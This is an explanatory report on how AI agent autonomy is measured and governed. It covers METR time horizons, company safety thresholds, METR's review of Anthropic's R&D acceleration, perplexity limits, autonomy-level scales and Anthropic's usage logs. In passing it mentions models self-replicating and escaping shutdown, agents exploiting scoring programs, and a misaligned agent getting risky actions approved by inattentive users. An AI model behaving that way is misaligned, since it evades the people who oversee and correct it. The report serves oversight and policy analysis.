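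Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Correcting for this mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell between 2 and 30 minutes, and makes little difference to the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

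They also calculated an ability score for each model that was not expressed in human time. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's. This suggests that METR ranks models well, but that its conversion into minutes and hours is less reliable than it looks. A regulator could probably rely on the chart to decide which of two models is more capable, but would find it harder to justify a threshold of exactly eight hours.

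Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a horizon to mean what people take it to mean:

- the tasks resemble real work;
- one number for difficulty and one for ability describe the results well enough;
- human time means the same thing for every task, and testers can measure it properly;
- human time predicts whether an AI will succeed;
- an equal increase in human time means an equal increase in difficulty.

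Their analysis tests only the last two and assumes the others. Even the fourth fails outside software. They cite earlier studies in which human time poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of workplace tasks. They also see no reason to expect the relationship to hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the maximum in METR's old suite. The week-long tasks in the November version are in that unexplored range.

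The human times themselves are uncertain. METR's technical note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's guesses within a factor of four. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If every task took half as long as METR recorded, for example, every horizon would halve but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error increased with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. A legal threshold depends on the horizon itself, which is less reliable than the growth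 rate.

Other researchers have used the method to calculate horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Their paper, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), recommends reading the horizons as compact summaries of results on one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of tasks and of human comparison.

### Why a horizon is neither running time nor independence

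METR says a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can act on its own. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. It can also work for far longer than its horizon if the work consists of separate pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If each of the 400 invoices in the opening example takes a clerk five minutes, the agent does about 33 hours of human work a month, but its longest task is five minutes. A model with a short horizon could therefore run the process for years without supervision.

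A long horizon does not mean that a model works independently in practice either. A firm may use a model that can do a week of programming and still review every line. The horizon measures how much a model can do on its own under test conditions, where nobody is allowed to intervene and mistakes do no damage.

The test conditions also favour the agent. Real work often involves colleagues, vague instructions and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's human testers knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for an employee who knows the code. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) notes that horizons on research work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than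 benchmark extrapolations suggest.

People often overlook these qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who post the chart online tend to imply that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. METR itself says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

### Autonomy as a trigger for safeguards

AI companies began using autonomy as a threshold well before METR published its first time horizon. Several have policies that name a dangerous capability, require tests for it, and commit the company to certain safeguards once a model has it. The safeguards usually include better protection against theft of the model and limits on how people can use it. Because tests are imperfect and models improve quickly, companies often set an early warning level below the threshold.

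The first policies focused mostly on the risk that a model might escape and survive on its own. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold at early signs that a model could replicate itself, defined as success on half of a set of test tasks. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the highest level of the "model autonomy" category if, for instance, it could support itself financially and copy itself with minimal human direction. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

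All three companies have since shifted their attention to models' ability to do AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with one for automating the work of its own researchers. It kept general autonomy only as a checkpoint, so a model that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours would get further tests but not automatically need stricter safeguards. OpenAI replaced "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement" in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had dropped its autonomy threshold by then.

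| Company | Earlier threshold | Later threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early signs of self-replication (2023) | Progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Surviving and replicating with minimal human direction (2023) | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (April 2025) |
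| Google DeepMind | Acquiring resources to run copies of itself (2024) | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI (September 2025) |

The shift presumably happened because a model that can copy itself does harm only if it escapes and nobody shuts it down, whereas faster AI research makes every other dangerous capability arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

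But the newer thresholds measure something other than autonomy. Anthropic's threshold, whose wording comes from Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), has two conditions. The company must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. A company could meet both conditions with thousands of agents that each do an hour's work and then wait for a person's approval. OpenAI's "high" level likewise describes an assistant. Only Google DeepMind's threshold for full automation clearly requires a system that works without people.

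Measuring a model's effect on how fast a laboratory progresses avoids the argument over whether test tasks resemble real work. However, the evidence accumulates inside the laboratory, after staff have started using the model. An outside tester can give a public model 228 tasks and publish the score, but cannot measure a laboratory's speed of progress without its cooperation.

### What outsiders could see at Anthropic

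METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much depends on that cooperation. In February Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automated research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to be much evidence of overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence.

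Anthropic gave METR much more information for its next assessment, including data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff (METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimated that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

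Anthropic's index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR cited no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Even with these figures, it is debatable whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it has. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The answer depends partly on how one reads the policy. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. But the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and a doubling that is 80% due to AI might qualify.

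The result also depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, by which time AI may already have been helping. Suppose that without this help Anthropic would have progressed at 80% of that period's rate. Then a pace of twice that period's rate would be 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 times the rate the policy refers to, well over the threshold. The low end of METR's range, 1.3, would become about 1.6, which is still under it.

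METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since a document meant to warn about faster AI progress should not contribute to it. But the redactions also serve the company's commercial interest, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive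 mattered. Mowshowitz points out that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its reviewers also saw the hidden evidence, so their judgment deserves more weight than a guess from public data. Even so, they found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might interpret it differently cannot examine it.

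Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference, because evidence about how quickly a laboratory is improving its models is among its most valuable secrets. A regulator with the power to demand documents could read such evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to do something similar by subpoenaing Anthropic.

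### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

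A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next one. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

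Perplexity tests have some advantages for a regulator. They take little time, they don't require anyone to time human experts or invent week-long tasks, and even very strong models still have room to improve on them. They could also give a more precise result than a time horizon with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

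His last point follows from how companies build agents. A model first learns to predict text, which lowers its perplexity. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to complete tasks, and can make it a much better agent without improving its predictions. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its agents more capable while its official score stayed the same. The company would also rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach agents to exploit a scoring program, the behaviour METR's reviewers have to look for.

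A developer could easily game the figure by training a model to do slightly worse on the test text while leaving its other abilities intact. Training compute is harder to game, as Heim and Koessler argued.

Even honest companies would need to agree on a unit for measuring how well a model predicts text. Two models might predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each needing 3,000 bits to correct its predictions. If one splits the text into 1,000 tokens, it needs 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. If the other splits it into 1,500 tokens, it needs 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2<sup>2</sup> = 4. Counting bits per letter would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to choose a text that no model had seen in training.

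It is also unclear where human ability would lie on this scale. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people were worse at this task than even fairly small models of the time, although those models failed at most of the work people do. The limits would therefore have to refer to differences between models, and setting them would require a separate argument about which difference is dangerous.

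A perplexity limit would also take almost no account of autonomy. A model gets the same score whether its developer only lets it answer questions or connects it to a bank account, because perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, which doesn't require giving it any tools.

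## Autonomy levels for AI agents

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington argue in their 2025 essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the request, either a person or another agent. Under this definition, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

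Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can only do arithmetic, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

### Five roles for the user

The essay's scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels by giving one agent the same request five times. The agent can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release.

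At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request and helps complete the code for a chart. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, perhaps giving the agent the reports to read and keeping the data analysis for themselves. If a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides whether to skip it. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

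At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the work but submits its plan for comment and asks which parts of the literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to edit its work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan only for information, chooses its own sources and data, and interrupts only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who receives a finished report and until then can only read the activity log or switch the agent off.

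| Level | User's role | Control the user must have | Example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Start or approve each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Take over the work and hand it back | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Give detailed feedback, not only approval | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Choose which actions need approval | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

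The difference between levels 3 and 4 is small. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent proposes a bulleted summary and asks the user to approve it. A developer could move an agent from one level to the other by rewording a few such questions.

The scale grades an agent's design, so it describes how much autonomy the agent is permitted, not how people behave when they use it. Feng and colleagues worry that people who approve a level 4 agent's actions will lose interest and approve everything, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

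The scale also doesn't explain how to choose a level. Zheng and colleagues find the user roles clear but object that the framework has no procedure for weighing an agent's abilities or the consequences of its mistakes. They describe how ExxonMobil chose levels for two of its own systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could plan and run a whole repair alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

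### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and setting. The issuer would be independent of the developer and could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent together with an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes.

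Other developers could consult the certificate before connecting their own agents to this one. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit. Certificates might also correct a weakness in company safety policies, which often ask whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. By that test, an agent that can earn money unaided looks riskier than one that needs a user to click to approve, but the difference in risk is small if the user always clicks.

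The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent or its setting. For instance, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask first. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker review for minor updates.

It is difficult to prove that an agent operates no higher than its certified autonomy level. Suppose an agent should ask before every payment but fails to ask in 1 task out of 200. A test of 50 tasks would miss the fault 78% of the time (0.995<sup>50</sup>), and the certificate's issuer would need about 600 tasks for a 95% chance of catching it. The proof is much easier if the harness blocks every payment until someone approves it, because the restriction does not depend on the model's behaviour.

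*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certification scheme in which each higher level of autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. That makes sense for testing whether an agent is safe to run unsupervised. Feng's certificates set a maximum level of autonomy, so they instead require evidence that the agent will not exceed it. A level 5 certificate would require no such evidence, because level 5 is the highest level.

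### What an assisted evaluation measures

An issuer needs a test of autonomy to check a developer's claim, and Feng and colleagues accept that capability benchmarks cannot provide one. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI is available to help the agent. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a threshold T, it is at level 5. If not, it tries again with the helper approving or rejecting its actions, then with the helper also giving advice, and so on with more help at each lower level until it reaches T. The least help it needs to reach T determines its level. Because an agent at level 1 would need five rounds, testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

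The essay defines autonomy by how much involvement the developer has built in, but this procedure measures the least involvement the agent can manage with. Feng and colleagues move between the two, first wanting to measure the involvement that an agent *requests* and, a paragraph later, the minimum it *needs*. These can differ, because a cautious agent may request approval for steps it could complete alone.

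The invoice agent from the opening example gets the same level under all three of the firm's arrangements, but that level depends on T. The agent handles 96 of 100 trial invoices correctly without help. If T is 95%, it reaches level 5, even in the arrangement where it may only draft payments. If T is 98%, it fails alone but should pass once a clerk rejects its mistakes, so it gets level 4, even in the arrangement where nobody checks its work.

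These results assume that testers switch off the agent's requests for approval in the first round. If the requests stay on, the drafting agent will wait for an answer that never comes, fail, and receive a lower level because of its design. The essay does not specify whether testers should switch them off. It also leaves no obvious place for an agent built to run alone that fails half its tasks. This agent is at level 5 by definition, but it cannot pass the level 5 test and has no way to accept help.

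Running the agent with its intended settings and recording what happens would match the definition more closely. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, does roughly this. It scores how often an agent takes the initiative during a task and who controls the decisions, then combines the two into a number between 0 and 1. This number is not meant to measure intelligence or performance. The paper recommends continuing to record it after deployment, because an agent's autonomy can change from task to task.

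Assisted evaluation could still be useful under another name. A firm that plans to supervise an agent anyway would want to know how much supervision the agent needs to be 98% reliable, and tests in which the agent works alone do not measure this.

### Reading the code without running the agent

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose inspecting an agent's orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. This costs less than testing a running agent and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the test. They score two attributes that affect an agent's impact (its actions and its environment) and three that affect oversight.

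| Attribute | Least autonomous | Middle | Most autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code it writes |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host machine | Internet and host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible but finite | No set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
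| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The method was tested on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Many of the attributes correspond to settings that an inspector can search for. The setting for human input, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Another determines whether the agent runs its code inside a container, which stops the code from altering the rest of the computer.

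Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven received the most autonomous score for human involvement. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests the makers of a popular framework can influence the safety of many products at once. One exception, Composio, consistently overrode the default and let agents run code outside a container.

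To check whether the scores depended on who assigned them, Cihon and colleagues calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The three researchers reached 0.64 overall, which they call substantial agreement. Kappa was highest for orchestration, at 0.67, and only 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to rate because developers often add their own tools or a second framework, which AutoGen's settings do not show. Observability was also hard to rate, with a kappa of 0.47. In the paper's table, five applications have dashboards or explanations for users, but according to its text, none scored that well.

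Code cannot show how an agent will behave in unforeseen situations or how its users will respond to it. An inspector at the invoice firm would find the €1,000 limit in the settings but would not learn whether the clerk reads drafts before approving them. Even the human-in-the-loop score can mislead, because an agent that consults its user may be directing several other agents that never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

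The results also go out of date quickly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) analysed the source code of 13 coding agents and tied each analysis to an exact version, because developers were changing several of the agents during the study. A rating based on code would therefore need renewing as often as one of Feng's certificates.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it selects a tool and the tool's inputs. At the fourth, it also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

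"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed," a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, argues that people give up some control with each level of autonomy and that the risks grow accordingly. It draws on a review of research and product marketing to assess how autonomy affects 14 values. Errors compound when an agent takes many actions, and threats to privacy, safety and security increase. The paper's main concern is the top level, where an agent writes its own code and may create a breach that nobody foresaw. When developers write all the code an agent can use, they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and recommends systems over which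 people keep some control.

The paper's own review, however, lists benefits that grow with autonomy, such as efficiency and help for disabled users. The conclusion therefore depends on a judgment that the last step adds little to these benefits. The paper does not test this judgment or estimate how often harm occurs at any step. The missile alarm is a strong argument for human checks on catastrophic, irreversible decisions but is less relevant to an agent that tidies a spreadsheet.

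The scale also ranks some agents oddly. A coding agent whose user approves every command is on the top step because it writes and runs code, while the invoice agent that pays everything unsupervised with a fixed payment tool is one step lower. Feng's scale would reverse the order. Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their text, where full autonomy means running self-written code "beyond predefined constraints". An approval requirement is presumably such a constraint.

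Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they suggest two exceptions. Some material may be so complex that a user's involvement makes the result worse. Developers may also be justified in building a level 5 agent for a closed environment, where its actions have no outside consequences. One of their examples of a level 5 system is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft and can do little harm beyond losing a game character.

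A closed environment is a predefined constraint, so Mitchell and colleagues might not count such an agent as fully autonomous, and the two papers disagree less than they appear to. In practice, it is hard to make sure that the environment is closed. It reportedly was not closed in the tests that Britain's data protection regulator asked about.

### How real products rate

The AI Agent Index, a public database, applies Feng's levels to products on sale. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and found that developers shared plenty of information about capabilities but little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used products in more depth, as they stood on 31 December 2025.

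| Product | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chat assistants | 1–3 | Wait for the user after each turn |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | Acts on websites but asks before steps such as checkout |
| Claude Code | 1–4 | Depends on the mode the user selects |
| Browser agents | 4–5 | Users have little chance to intervene during a task |
| Business agents, during design | 1–2 | Customer sets triggers and limits |
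| Business agents, once running | 3–5 | Events such as a new email can start them |

Most products span several levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resembles a simple chatbot in its planning mode, but it can take many steps without asking when automatic approval is on. A law that applied from level 4 upwards would cover it only in the second mode. SAE avoids a similar problem with cars by assigning levels to features rather than whole vehicles.

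Developers disclose least about some of the most autonomous products. The Index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 products, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. Information was missing for 44% of the fields for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business agents. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, shared the highest autonomy rating in the Index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it and no outside testing. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Only four products had safety documentation for the agent itself, not just the underlying model. Four products that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

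The ratings come from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. The team did not test how the agents behave, so the ratings are only as accurate as the companies' descriptions. They are also almost a year old. Code inspection could not easily replace them, because 23 of the products are entirely closed source.

### Whether raters agree

A second annotator reviewed every entry in the Index, and the team resolved discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350. But those entries include simple facts such as prices, and the paper gives no separate agreement figure for autonomy levels. Feng was also one of the annotators, so the team knew the scale far better than an ordinary inspector would.

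Most 2026 studies that measured agreement between raters had them rate something other than an agent's autonomy. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two people rated how much work users had delegated to AI in 20 sessions, using a five-level scale. They chose the same level in only half of the sessions but never differed by more than one level. Their weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, was 0.65. That may be good enough for research, but whether a rule that starts at level 4 applies could depend on who did the rating.

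Agreement was much higher (kappa 0.94) in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), where two researchers classified how much autonomy software developers said they would accept, though they were rating people's answers and not agents. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of agent projects, and two panels gave the same level to 27 of 30 projects when they worked from the same file of evidence. When the files differed, agreement on whether there was enough evidence to rate a feature fell from 0.79 to 0.57. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise when raters choose what evidence to look at, before they apply the scale. One person made all six assessments in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), so the scale's reliability is unknown.

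None of these studies tested whether independent raters would assign the same agent the same level on Feng's scale, which is what a regulator would most need to know. Zheng and colleagues also leave how level assignments vary to future work.

Even raters who agree perfectly will get different results if they use different scales. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the Index puts some products at level 5. The Index also treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of A.3 as equivalent to Feng's level 2. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that send email, run commands and manage files on their own, which sounds like level 4 or 5 on Feng's scale. But the paper places them at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, because they cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond them and hand it to a person. Learning to do this would raise an agent's level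 on Mirsky's scale but might lower it on Feng's, because the agent would involve its user more often.

Some organisations may soon depend on such ratings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers companies a tool that combines Feng's levels with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve risk factors. An agent at Level 5, or with a 3 on any factor, is placed in the high-risk tier, which calls for measures such as outside validation. Companies choose the level and scores themselves, and Liu and colleagues admit that different interpretations can change the result.

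One example given with the rubric places a typical agent for purchases and payments in the medium tier, partly because the agent gets a 1 for its authority to act. The rubric reserves that score for agents that only read or advise, and gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. An invoice agent that pays suppliers unsupervised would get a 3, and that score alone would make it high-risk.

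## How much independence coding agents have in use

The AI Agent Index based its ratings on documents and demonstrations. Measuring how independently people let agents work in practice requires usage logs, and the companies that sell the agents hold most of these. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed figures, nearly all about agents that write software.

### What Anthropic recorded

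Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code and from the public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. In Claude Code, researchers can follow a whole session from the first request to the result. The API traffic covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same agent, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept staff from reading it.

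For Claude Code, the main measure is turn duration, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

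The study also looked at two ways of supervising the agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Users could also interrupt it while it worked.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

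Experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes that they still oversee the agent but have switched from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, though there are other ways to read the figures. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the tool from the beginning, in which case part of the trend reflects who keeps using it rather than changes in users' behavior. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share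 also applies to experienced users, they interrupt to give Claude missing context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns.

### Three sources of autonomy

Anthropic's central claim is that the model, the user and the product "co-construct" an agent's autonomy in use. The model contributes by deciding when to stop. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Users contribute through the freedom they grant and the tasks they choose, and the product contributes through its settings, especially the default.

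The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. This is some evidence that autonomy depends on more than what the model can do. It suggests that users were getting more ambitious or more trusting, or that the software around the model was improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

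Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes. It also warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since a time horizon does not measure how long a model runs. A sensible user would not leave an agent alone on a five-hour task that it had an even chance of getting wrong, so some of the apparently unused autonomy may reflect justified caution.

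If three causes jointly produce an agent's autonomy, no test before release can establish how autonomous the agent will be, because two of those causes are missing from the test. The provider can still predict some of the agent's autonomy, since it controls the model and the default settings.

### Risk and autonomy in a million actions

Claude gave each API tool call two scores from 1 to 10, one for risk (the harm an error could cause) and one for autonomy (how far the agent seemed to act without explicit instructions). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

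| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most actions were low-risk. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. People were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

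Meeting reminders and cryptocurrency trading have nearly the same autonomy score, so a rule based on that score alone would treat them alike. Their risk scores are also close, although a bad trade can do far more harm than an unnecessary reminder. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and describes the results as suitable only for comparing actions with one another. A regulator would have to define what a score of 6 means before attaching a duty to autonomy scores above 6.

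The company also cannot tell real actions from rehearsed ones. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it does not know whether anyone executed the trades.

### How well the measures work

Turn duration can rise or fall without any change in an agent's independence. Anthropic sells a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 18 minutes in that mode, although the agent would make the same decisions with no more help. Running several subagents at once also shortens turns, while a slow test program lengthens them. Duration also doesn't distinguish a user who watches the screen for 45 minutes from one who leaves.

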